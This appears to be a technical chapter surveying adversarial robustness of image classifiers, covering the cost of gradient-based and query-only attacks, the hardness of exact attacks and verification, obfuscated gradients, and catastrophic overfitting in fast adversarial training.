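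The argument's weak point is that it needs U to be small. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, the formula guarantees adversarial examples for 85% of images if U = 1, but for none once U passes 7. U equals 1 only if the class is random noise, with every possible picture equally likely. In real pictures of cats or trucks, neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the pictures occupy a tiny part of the cube and U is enormous.

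Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) formalised this objection in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning that nearly all its images fall in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with d. A robust classifier exists if every class is localised in its own region and the regions are far enough apart. Localisation alone is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same small region. In one of their examples, the first class is concentrated around one pole of a sphere and the second is spread over the rest. U is infinite for the first class, so the guarantee of adversarial examples is vacuous, and a single flat boundary separates the classes robustly.

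To test whether real images are localised, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the volume of a box around each class in their three datasets, writing it as e^(−λd). The average λ for the seeds rose from 0.80 at 32×32 to 2.91 at 96×96, so the volume shrank even faster than exponentially. The exact values are uncertain because the measurement needed at least 30,000 images per class, most of which they made by flipping, rotating and otherwise altering the originals, but the conclusion does not depend on precise values. At λ = 0.8, the guarantee would apply only to attacks that change a typical value by about half of the brightness range, while the attacks in their experiments typically needed a hundredth of the range or less.

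Shafahi and colleagues doubted that dimension caused the vulnerability. They proved that enlarging MNIST digits by copying pixels leaves the best achievable robustness per pixel unchanged. They also compared digits enlarged to 56×56 (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 images (3,072 values). Both datasets have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect directly from image datasets and concluded that it can't be the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

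Geometry therefore does not prove that high-resolution classifiers must be fragile. There is stronger evidence that their fragility comes from the large input gradients that networks start with and that ordinary training leaves in place. Nobody has shown how robust the best possible classifier of natural images would be, because that depends on how far apart the classes are, which there is no practical way to measure.

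### What a backward pass saves

The ℓ∞ budget around an image is a d-dimensional box with 2^d corners. For a linear model, the worst point is always a corner. Moon, An and Song (2019) found in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* that PGD on deep networks also ends with most values at the edge of the budget if it runs until it converges. Checking every corner is infeasible because there are about 10^925 of them for a 32×32 colour image and 10^45,313 for a 224×224 one.

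The signs of a linear model's weights show which corner of the allowed perturbation box maximizes the loss. Finding the exact maximum for a deep network is NP-hard, so projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a high loss by taking repeated steps along the gradient.

One backward pass computes all d components of the gradient at once and takes about as much computation as one extra forward pass. The number of steps doesn't have to rise with d either, since each step changes every input value at the same time. Five steps of 2 brightness levels can move every value from its original level to the edge of a budget of 8, whether the picture has 3,072 values or 150,528. Moon and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with 268,203 input values, using 20 steps of PGD. The attack succeeded on 99.9% of images with a budget of 0.05 (about 13 brightness levels) and on 99.5% with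 a budget of 0.01.

### Attacking without gradients

An attacker who can only send pictures to a network and read its answers, as with a commercial image-recognition service, cannot run a backward pass. The attacker can instead estimate the gradient by finite differences, which means recording the loss with one input value raised slightly and again with it lowered slightly, then dividing the difference in loss by the distance between the two points. This takes two calls to the network per input value, so one gradient for an input with d values takes 2d calls, or 6,144 for a 32×32 colour image and 301,056 for a 224×224 one. The attacker would have to repeat these calls at every step of PGD.

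For a convolutional network of fixed design, the computation per call is also proportional to d, so the computation for one gradient grows with the square of d. Going from 32×32 to 224×224 inputs multiplies it by about 2,400.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates that computing one full gradient for Inception v3 would take 536,406 calls to the network, or about three hours at 20 milliseconds per call. Its attack instead estimates the slope for 128 input values at a time and updates those before going on. It also searches for a low-resolution perturbation first and concentrates on the pixels that matter most.

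Later attacks needed far fewer calls, partly because a poor estimate of the gradient is often good enough. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) gave a one-step attack the correct sign for a random 20% of the input values and random signs for the rest. It still fooled an ImageNet classifier on more than 60% of images. The linear model helps explain this, because such an attack achieves on average a fifth of the worst change in the score. For the 224×224 image this is 2.4, more than a perfect attack achieves on the 32×32 image.

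An attacker can estimate the gradient by measuring the slope of the loss along random directions. Each measurement compares the loss at two points on opposite sides of the current picture, and the estimate is the sum of the directions, each weighted by its slope. This method is called natural evolution strategies, or NES. Ilyas and colleagues proved that NES is close to the best possible method if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance.

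In practice, attackers know something about the gradient before they estimate it. Gradients at successive steps are very similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 would mean the same direction). The gradient also tends to be similar at neighbouring pixels, so an attacker can estimate one value for a whole tile of them. On images where NES succeeded, using both facts cut the average number of calls from 1,735 to 703.

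Other attacks do not estimate gradients. Moon and colleagues set every value of the perturbation to +ε or −ε and search over these choices, starting with coarse blocks. For Inception v3, they divide the perturbation into an 8×8 grid for each of the three colours, which leaves 192 choices instead of 268,203. The attack switches a block's sign if that raises the loss, and later splits the blocks into smaller ones. *Square Attack* (2019), which later became part of AutoAttack, is simpler. It starts with random vertical stripes, then repeatedly changes the colour of a randomly placed square, keeping each change that helps.

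The table compares attacks on Inception v3 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The attacks without gradients had a limit of 10,000 calls per image, and the averages include only successful attempts.

| Attack | Average calls or steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 77.8% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, with both kinds of prior knowledge | 1,117 | 95.4% |
| Moon and colleagues | 722 | 98.5% |
| *Square Attack* | 197 | 99.7% |
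| PGD, with gradients | 20 | 99.9% |

On VGG-16, another undefended ImageNet network, *Square Attack* needed a median of one call, so the opening stripes were usually enough. Squares work well because convolutional filters respond to patches of neighbouring pixels. When the attack changed the same number of scattered pixels instead, the average on ResNet-50 rose from 73 calls to 339.

More recent attacks have reduced the calls further in some settings. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports an average of 2.12 calls to make an ImageNet network give a chosen wrong label, with a success rate of 93.7%. The attacker first has to train a generative model for 100 epochs, so much of the work happens before the first call. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) describes an attack that needs more calls than Square Attack on average on ImageNet, but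 fewer on difficult images. For the hardest 5% on Inception v3, Square Attack took 2,779 calls on average. All these attackers can see the network's scores. Moon and colleagues reported in 2019 that attackers who could see only the final label typically needed up to a million calls per image.

### One error or the worst point

The linear model also makes it possible to compare the calls needed to cause an error with those needed for a strong attack. Suppose an attacker measures the slope along k random directions, with k much smaller than d. These directions typically capture a fraction √(k/d) of the gradient's length. If the attacker then moves by a total ℓ2 distance of ε√d along the estimated gradient, the score changes by about

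$$\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\times\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{k}$$

Without gradients, the number of measurements it takes to shift the score by a fixed amount need not grow with the dimension d. With ε = 8/255, about 41 measurements are enough to shift the score by 0.2 for both the small image and the large one. But that shift is 12% of the maximum for the small image and less than 2% for the large one. A strong attack takes a number of measurements proportional to d. Reaching half of the maximum takes d/4 measurements, which is 768 for the small image and 37,632 for the large one.

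Experiments on real networks, which are not linear, also show that the number of calls depends on much more than d. Moon and colleagues ran their attack on the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD-7. It succeeded on 48.0% of images, with an average of 1,261 calls. On the undefended Inception v3, which has 87 times as many input values, it succeeded on 98.5%, with an average of 722. The perturbation budget was larger for Inception v3, which accounts for some of the difference. With a budget of 0.01, less than a third of the CIFAR-10 one, the attack on Inception v3 took 2,141 calls on average but still succeeded on 81.3% of images.

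MNIST images have only 784 values, but the search for the last few errors of a defended network was even longer. *Square Attack* allowed 20,000 calls to the network per run and 50 runs per image, or up to a million calls, on another network by Mądry and colleagues. This lowered measured robust accuracy to 88.25%, slightly above the 88.13% reached by the best attack with gradients. Even at this low dimension, looking for the rare errors that remained after training had removed the easy ones took many calls.

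The costs that depend on d therefore fall on different people:

| Cost | Growth with d | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every corner of the budget | 2^d | Nobody, since it is impossible |
| Calls for one full gradient by finite differences | 2d | Attackers without gradients |
| Calls to cause one error in an undefended network | No fixed rate; often tens to thousands | Attackers without gradients |
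| Backward passes for one full gradient | Always one | Developers, and attackers who have the weights |
| Computation per pass, for a fixed convolutional design | Proportional to d | Whoever runs the network |

A developer who trains a network adversarially has its weights, and so avoids the first three. Each pass takes more computation on larger images. Whether larger images also require more attack steps depends on how the loss curves within the perturbation budget, which the input dimension d alone does not determine.

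## Why deep networks leave no cheap exact attack

For a linear model, one gradient step finds the most damaging change within the budget, because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so the best direction at the original image can lead to a lower loss further on. No known method finds the worst change quickly for every network, and complexity theory gives good reason to think none exists. Searching in many small steps often comes close to the worst change, but gives no proof that the result is close.

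### A network made of linear pieces

Many of the networks in this research use ReLUs. For a given image, each ReLU is either on, passing its value through, or off, giving zero. As long as a change to the image switches none of them, every layer only multiplies and adds, so the class scores are a linear function of the pixels. When a ReLU switches, the network enters another linear piece, with a different gradient. A backward pass computes the gradient of the current piece, but not where that piece ends or what the next one looks like.

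*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) isolates this effect in networks with a single input value and 200 ReLUs in each layer. Even with one input, the gradient is discontinuous, and the paper compares its behaviour with random noise.

A single ReLU is enough to defeat a one-step attack. Suppose an attack can change one input value by any δ between −ε and ε, and the loss changes by

$$\delta - 3\max(0,\; \delta - 0.4\varepsilon)$$

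The ReLU is off while δ is below 0.4ε, and the loss rises with slope 1. Beyond that point the ReLU is on, and the loss falls with slope 2. The highest gain is 0.4ε, at δ = 0.4ε. FGSM sees a positive slope at the start and moves the full distance to δ = ε, where the loss is 0.8ε lower than with no attack at all. Four sign steps of 0.25ε do better:

| Step | Slope before the step | New δ | Change in loss from the start |
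|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0.25ε | +0.25ε |
| 2 | +1 | 0.5ε | +0.2ε |
| 3 | −2 | 0.25ε | +0.25ε |
| 4 | +1 | 0.5ε | +0.2ε |

The search ends at half of the highest gain, and further steps of this size would only repeat the last two rows. Once the search has crossed the peak, it stays within one step of the peak, so a step size of α leaves the loss at most 2α below its highest value. Halving the step size halves this maximum error, but the attack then needs twice as many steps to cover the same distance.

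Smaller steps do not help if the search climbs the wrong peak. Adding a second ReLU term, 4 max(0, −δ − 0.5ε), creates a higher peak at the opposite edge of the budget, where the gain is now ε. The slope at the original value is still +1, so an attack that starts there moves away from the higher peak, however small its steps. Only starting points below −0.5ε, a quarter of the range, lead to the higher peak, so ten random starts would all miss it about 6% of the time.

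With more input values, good starting points can become very rare. If 20 values each contributed a separate loss of this shape, only about one random start in a trillion would lead to the highest peak for all of them. An attacker who knew the contributions were separate could solve for each value on its own, but this doesn't work in a real network because each ReLU combines many values.

### How curvature limits a single step

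Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure how far the loss departs from the gradient's prediction. Their local linearity measure is the largest error of that prediction anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^{T}\nabla_x L(x) \right|$$

If γ is zero, the loss is linear within the budget and FGSM is exact. In the first one-value example, γ is 1.8ε because the gradient predicts that the full step will raise the loss by ε, but the loss falls by 0.8ε.

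This measure also limits how far a one-step attack's gain can fall below the maximum. FGSM chooses the change with the largest predicted gain. Its true gain is at least that prediction minus γ, and no other change can gain more than that prediction plus γ. FGSM therefore falls short of the maximum by at most 2γ.

For a smooth loss, γ depends on the curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. If the curvature is at most H in every direction, then

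$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,H\,d\,\varepsilon^2$$

The gain that the gradient predicts is proportional to the budget ε, but this limit on the error is proportional to ε², so a single step becomes less reliable as the budget grows. The limit also depends on the input dimension d because the change can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d. The actual error need not grow with d, since H may be smaller for larger images and the loss curves less in most directions than in the worst one.

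Training on a stronger attack also reduces the curvature, which makes the network's loss easier to search. Qin and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps and estimated γ throughout training, using a 50-step search and a budget of 8/255. γ was around 10 with one or two training steps and around 0.1 with four or more. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of only 2.3, so when γ is 10 the gradient can predict the loss elsewhere in the budget very poorly. When γ is 0.1, it predicts the loss well nearly everywhere in the budget.

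### Finding the exact maximum

An exact attack on a ReLU network has to account for every linear piece within the perturbation budget. If we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, finding the largest gap between a wrong class's score and the correct class's score is a linear program. It maximises a linear function under linear constraints, which standard software can do efficiently. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ such patterns. Many of them cannot occur, but a solver has to rule them out.

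In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a solver that avoids checking most of the patterns and tested it on prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. Each network has only five inputs, but its 300 ReLUs allow up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, so the problem can be hard even with few inputs.

The main idea of Reluplex, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains, is to wait as long as possible before deciding whether a ReLU is on or off. Reluplex lets a ReLU's input and output temporarily disagree, then tries to repair the mismatch. It splits the problem into on and off cases only after repeated repairs of the same ReLU. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs settled the rest. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for verifying convolutional networks, still splits some ReLUs to guarantee that the search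 ends.

Even with these savings, the time rises steeply with the budget. These are the times Reluplex took to prove that one input to an aircraft network had no adversarial example:

| Budget, on the network's own input scale | Time |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 seconds |
| 0.025 | 3.7 minutes |
| 0.05 | 22 minutes |
| 0.075 | 72 minutes |
| 0.1 | 4 hours |

With a budget ten times as large, the computation took about 2,400 times as long, probably because many more ReLUs could be either on or off.

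### What the hardness theorems prove

Better solvers have limits too, unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Whether an image has an adversarial example within the budget is a question in NP, because checking a candidate takes only a forward pass and a measurement of the change. An NP-complete problem is among the hardest in the class, since a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, though nobody has proved it.

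Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input to a ReLU network meets given linear conditions on the inputs and outputs. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) extends this result to the special case of attacking a classifier. Both proofs start from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three terms with "or", such as "a or not b or c". The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

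The proof turns any such formula into a network and an image:

- The image has one value per variable, and every value starts at 1/2. The budget is also 1/2, so an attack can move each value anywhere between 0 and 1. Values above 1/2 stand for true and the others for false.
- The first layers use ReLUs to turn each value into exactly 0 or 1. This is possible because computers store numbers with limited precision, so a steep enough ramp acts as a step.
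- The next layers evaluate the clauses. "Not q" becomes 1 − q. For three terms, Katz and colleagues use 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is.
- The network outputs class 1 if every clause is true and class 0 otherwise. An extra rule puts the starting image in class 0.

An adversarial example for this network is an image in class 1, and reading off its values gives a solution to the formula. If no adversarial example exists, the formula has no solution. Constructing the network is quick, so a fast exact attack on all ReLU classifiers would also solve 3SAT quickly.

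Robust training poses a harder problem, which is to decide whether any weights keep the class the same under every change within the budget. There is no obvious quick way to check a proposed set of weights, because that means proving that no attack works. Σ₂ᵖ ("sigma-two-p") is the class of questions with the form "is there an A such that, for every B, a certain condition holds?" Computer scientists expect its hardest problems to stay hard even with a machine that answers any NP question instantly.

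Marro and Lombardi proved that finding weights that make a ReLU network robust on even one input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ. Their proof again starts from a logical formula, but it represents some variables by weights and the others by input values. Robust weights correspond to values of the first group that make the formula false whatever values the second group takes.

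The question would be trivial if the weights were unrestricted, because a network that puts every image in the same class is perfectly robust. The proof therefore fixes most of the network and restricts the adjustable weights to 0 or 1. It does not require the network to be accurate.

Marro and Lombardi argue that the gap between the two problems helps explain why attackers keep breaking published defences. The theorems alone are weak evidence for this because they concern the worst case over all possible networks, including networks built to encode logic puzzles, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such networks. The theorems do not show that trained image classifiers are hard to attack, or that the difficulty grows with image size.

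They also don't rule out attacks that are nearly exact. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows that some of these are out of reach too, when changes are measured by the sum of their absolute values. Unless every NP problem has a fast solution, no fast method can guarantee an estimate of the smallest harmful change within a factor of about ln n (about 9 for 10,000 neurons) for every network with n neurons. This is also a worst-case result.

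Like linear models, classifiers that use a quadratic polynomial allow fast attacks with guarantees. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) gives an algorithm that either proves no adversarial example exists within the budget or finds one within a somewhat larger budget. The extra allowance grows slowly, in proportion to √log d, where d is the number of inputs.

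Weng and colleagues also developed fast methods that prove a weaker statement about ReLU networks. One of them encloses the output of an undetermined ReLU between two parallel lines. For example, if the ReLU's input y is between −1 and 1, its output lies between 0.5y and 0.5(y + 1). Carrying these limits through the layers gives a range for each class score, and if no wrong class can overtake the correct one, the image has no adversarial example. On small networks, the methods certified distances within a factor of two to three of the exact answer and ran more than 10,000 times as fast as Reluplex. They could handle networks with over 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds. But they do not produce the adversarial examples that ordinary adversarial training needs, and their limits can be too loose to settle whether one exists.

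### How close practical attacks come

Marro and Lombardi compared ordinary attacks with MIPVerify, an exact solver. They used about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with nine small networks for each dataset. They ran seven attacks, including FGSM, PGD and random noise, to search for the closest adversarial example in ℓ∞ distance, and kept the best result for each image.

The closest adversarial example the attacks found was, on average, 4.65% further from the original image than the true closest one on MNIST and 2.04% further on CIFAR-10. Running the attacks more slowly, with more steps, made little difference, giving 4.09% and 2.21%. An error of 2% rarely matters in practice. For example, with a budget of 8 brightness levels, an attack that overestimates every distance by 2% fails only on images whose true distance is between about 7.84 and 8 levels.

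The faster attacks took about eight hours in total on a desktop with one consumer GPU. The slower attacks, the exact solver and the test runs took about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster, or a little over one core-hour for each combination of image and network. The largest network had only about 80,000 parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues' largest run trained a network about 4,600 times that size on 500 million examples. Even at the rate for the tiny networks, running an exact search on all 500 million examples would take one processor core about 60,000 years.

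These results probably make the attacks look slightly better than they are. In its main run, the solver had up to two hours per problem and proved an exact answer for 56% to 100% of them, depending on the network. Marro and Lombardi left out the unsolved cases, and attacks may do worst on those. The networks were also weak classifiers, with at most 56% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Even the faster version of PGD used 200 steps per search and repeated the search with different budgets, whereas adversarial training typically runs one search of about ten steps.

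For larger networks there is no exact answer to compare with, so the evidence comes from comparing many searches. Mądry and colleagues started searches from 100,000 random points around each image. The searches reached loss peaks of similar height, but the peaks were about as far apart as random points in the budget, and the directions to them from the original image were nearly at right angles. Between two peaks the loss dipped, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point. A search can therefore reach a high loss without finding the highest peak.

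Random starts are still a poor way to detect a rare, much higher peak. If the starting points that lead to it fill one hundred-thousandth of the perturbation budget, 100,000 random starts have a 37% chance of all missing it. In thousands of dimensions, those starting points could fill a far smaller fraction.

Other experiments show that restarts do help. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced the FAB attack, reports that most attacks benefit from them, especially on networks trained for robustness. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts per image raised PGD's success rate on vision transformers and CLIP models. These findings are compatible with Mądry and colleagues' results, because a small difference in loss can change the predicted label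 of an image near the boundary between two classes.

How much a search misses also depends on the network. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was less than two points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD. Qin and colleagues found a gap of more than nine points on their own adversarially trained WideResNet-40-8. Its accuracy was 56.32% under a 20-step attack, which they classed as weak, and 46.89% under an attack that searched separately for each wrong class.

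### Replacing the limit with a penalty

The inner maximisation becomes much easier if the loss is smooth and the attack pays a large enough penalty for distance. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use this to train networks with a provable guarantee. In the ℓ2 version, a penalty replaces the hard limit ε:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2$$

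The penalty curves downwards by λ in every direction. If the loss never curves upwards by more than H, a λ greater than H makes the whole expression curve downwards everywhere. It then has a single peak, which gradient ascent reaches from any starting point.

The search is also fast when λ is well above H. With a step size of 1/λ, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the peak by at most H/λ. If λ is twice H, ten steps leave less than 0.1% of the original distance. If λ is only 10% above H, ten steps can leave as much as 39%.

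The penalty also limits how much the attack can change the input. At the peak, the loss gradient balances the gradient of the penalty, so the length of δ equals the length of the loss gradient there divided by λ. A larger penalty therefore makes the search easier but the perturbation smaller. Sinha and colleagues accordingly claim guarantees only for small to moderate robustness. The penalty also corresponds to a limit on the average distance over the dataset, not on the change to each image, so a developer cannot set it to enforce the usual limit of 8/255.

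The method also needs smooth activation functions. A ReLU's gradient jumps at its kink, so no finite H limits the curvature, and Sinha and colleagues proved that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for ReLU networks. They suggest smooth alternatives such as the exponential linear unit, which replaces the kink with a curve. Even then, training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training at the time. The penalty gives the inner search a guarantee, but the search still takes several steps for each example.

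### When the gradient misleads the attack

An attack can take hundreds of steps and still be weak if the gradients point the wrong way. Its low success rate then makes the network look robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. The paper's adapted attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

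Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 brightness levels before the image reaches the network. A very small change usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress, however many steps it takes. But a change of 8 levels can still alter the rounded image. Athalye and colleagues bypass such defences by keeping the rounding in the forward pass and ignoring it in the backward pass. These gradients are approximate, so the attack often needs more steps.

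Random changes to the image or network also make gradients unreliable for an attack, because the gradient from one pass may not suit the next. The attacker can average the gradients from several passes, but the computation per step then grows in proportion to the number of passes. Defences that repeatedly feed a network's output back into it can make gradients vanish or explode. The attacker can sometimes get around this by rewriting the problem so that the search avoids the repeated computation.

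Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing for one of these reasons:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step attack, which suggests that the longer search is getting stuck.
- Attacks without gradients succeed more often than attacks with them.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images, even though it could replace the image completely.
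- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks showed none of these signs, but passing the checks does not prove robustness. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues studied defences that add random noise to the network and warned that the five signs do not cover every case of misleading gradients.

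Adversarial training can unintentionally produce misleading gradients. The network can reach a low loss at the points the attack finds either by becoming robust or by developing a loss surface so uneven that a short search misses stronger adversarial examples. Qin and colleagues attribute the very high γ of their networks trained with one or two attack steps to this unevenness. Training loss alone doesn't show which has happened. With one-step attacks, the network can shift suddenly from robustness to misleading gradients, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

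## What goes wrong when training uses a weak attack

Training on FGSM takes about a fifth as much computation as training on PGD-10. The saving is useful only if the network also resists attacks stronger than the one it trained on, and in the first large experiments it did not. Later work made one-step training succeed at small perturbation budgets, but also found that training can go well for many epochs before the network suddenly loses nearly all its robustness.

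### One-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with 50 machines. They replaced half of each batch with attacked images and drew the budget for each image at random, up to 16 brightness levels. Their attack took one step towards the class that the network considered least likely. They then tested the network against the same one-step attack and against a version that took up to 20 small steps towards the same class:

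| Test attack | Training | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One step | Adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Many steps | Adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

The adversarially trained network's accuracy under one-step attacks was within about four percentage points of its 77.6% accuracy on clean inputs, but under multi-step attacks it did little better than an ordinary network. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step attacks, but gained no robustness from it and suggested that robustness to these attacks might require much larger networks.

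Kurakin and colleagues found a second problem, which they called label leaking, when they trained networks on FGSM itself. The networks classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, because FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient and inadvertently puts information about that label into the image.

A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose a positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". FGSM lowers the score of every cat picture by subtracting a fixed pattern, ε times the signs of the weights, and raises the score of every dog picture by adding the same pattern. A more flexible network can learn to read the label from whether the pattern was added or subtracted, without becoming any better at recognising cats. In a deep network the pattern varies from image to image, but Kurakin and colleagues believe that a single step is still predictable enough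 to learn.

Label leaking disappeared when the attack either ignored the true label or took many steps. The paper therefore advised against using FGSM with the true label to test robustness. However, label leaking cannot explain the failures in the table, because the attack there never used the true label.

### Fast training from a random start

Researchers long dismissed FGSM training as ineffective. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived it with a small change. They start the attack at a random point η within the budget instead of at the original image:

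$$\delta = \Pi\Big(\eta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big)$$

As in PGD, Π clips the result to the budget. The best step size, α, was 1.25ε. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 with ε = 8/255, tested with 50-step PGD and ten random restarts:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
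| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues used a weaker attack than PGD-7 and reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes on one consumer GPU. On the same hardware, Mądry and colleagues' original code took 4,966 minutes to train a different network with PGD-7. Most of this 780-fold difference came from factors other than the attack. Wong and colleagues also used half-precision arithmetic and a cyclic learning rate, which raises and then lowers the size of the weight updates so that training needs fewer epochs. With the same techniques, PGD-7 reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so the weaker attack alone made training 2.8 times faster.

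Wong, Rice and Kolter trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in 12.1 hours on four consumer GPUs. Robust accuracy was 43.4% with a perturbation budget of 2/255 and 30.2% with 4/255. Shafahi and colleagues' "free" method, which reuses each gradient for both the attack and the weight update, took 52.2 hours and reached 43.3% and 31.1% at the same budgets.

Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM from a random start is as effective as PGD for training. Their best evidence is on MNIST, where they used an exact solver, which misleading gradients cannot affect. With a perturbation budget of 0.1 on the 0–1 scale, the solver proved 96.8% of test images safe for the FGSM network and 96.7% for the PGD network. The claim is too strong for CIFAR-10, where PGD-7 was 4.6 points better in their own table.

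### Catastrophic overfitting, step by step

Two of the FGSM runs in the table ended with no robustness, a failure Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) studied this failure by tracking gradient alignment during a CIFAR-10 run with ε = 8/255. Gradient alignment is the cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. If the loss were linear, the alignment would be 1.

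1. At first the loss is close to linear within the budget. Gradient alignment is high, and PGD finds an average loss at most 5% higher than FGSM does.
2. The weight updates lower the loss only at the points where the attack lands, a full step away from each image. One way to do this is to make the loss curve sharply along the attack direction, so that it rises and then falls again before the end of the step.
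3. FGSM now steps over the peak and lands where the loss is low. In this run, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.
4. The altered images are now about as easy as clean ones, so training no longer maintains robustness. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, all within about an epoch.

*SORA* found direct evidence of this curvature by testing a failed network with FGSM steps of different lengths. The network, which had trained with steps of 8 brightness levels, was still accurate after steps of 6 levels but not after steps of 2. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting, because the network resists perturbations of particular sizes but not the range between them. Wong and colleagues had seen a related sign in that PGD on a failed network tended to stop inside the budget instead of at its edge.

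Catastrophic overfitting can occur even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter became an edge detector that amplified noise so strongly that a tiny change to the image switched on many ReLUs. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters that caused the overfitting in deep networks.

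High curvature explains why FGSM stops working, but not why further training fails to repair the damage. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 25 batches and found that the collapse took only 75 batches. Pan also kept a moving average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69–77% of the robust accuracy. The training loss therefore provides almost no gradient back towards the robust weights.

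*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also describes the collapse, as the network forgetting nearly all the features that several classes share. The measurements come from before and after the collapse, so they don't show whether the forgetting causes it or results from it.

### How to detect it

A developer who measures accuracy only against the training attack will see it improve. Wong and colleagues also run a 5-step PGD attack on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch, which adds negligible computation because a CIFAR-10 epoch has about 390 batches. If accuracy against this attack suddenly drops, the developer can stop training and keep the earlier weights. The resulting network keeps some robustness, but it has had less training, and in the table above its clean accuracy was 14 points lower than that of the full run.

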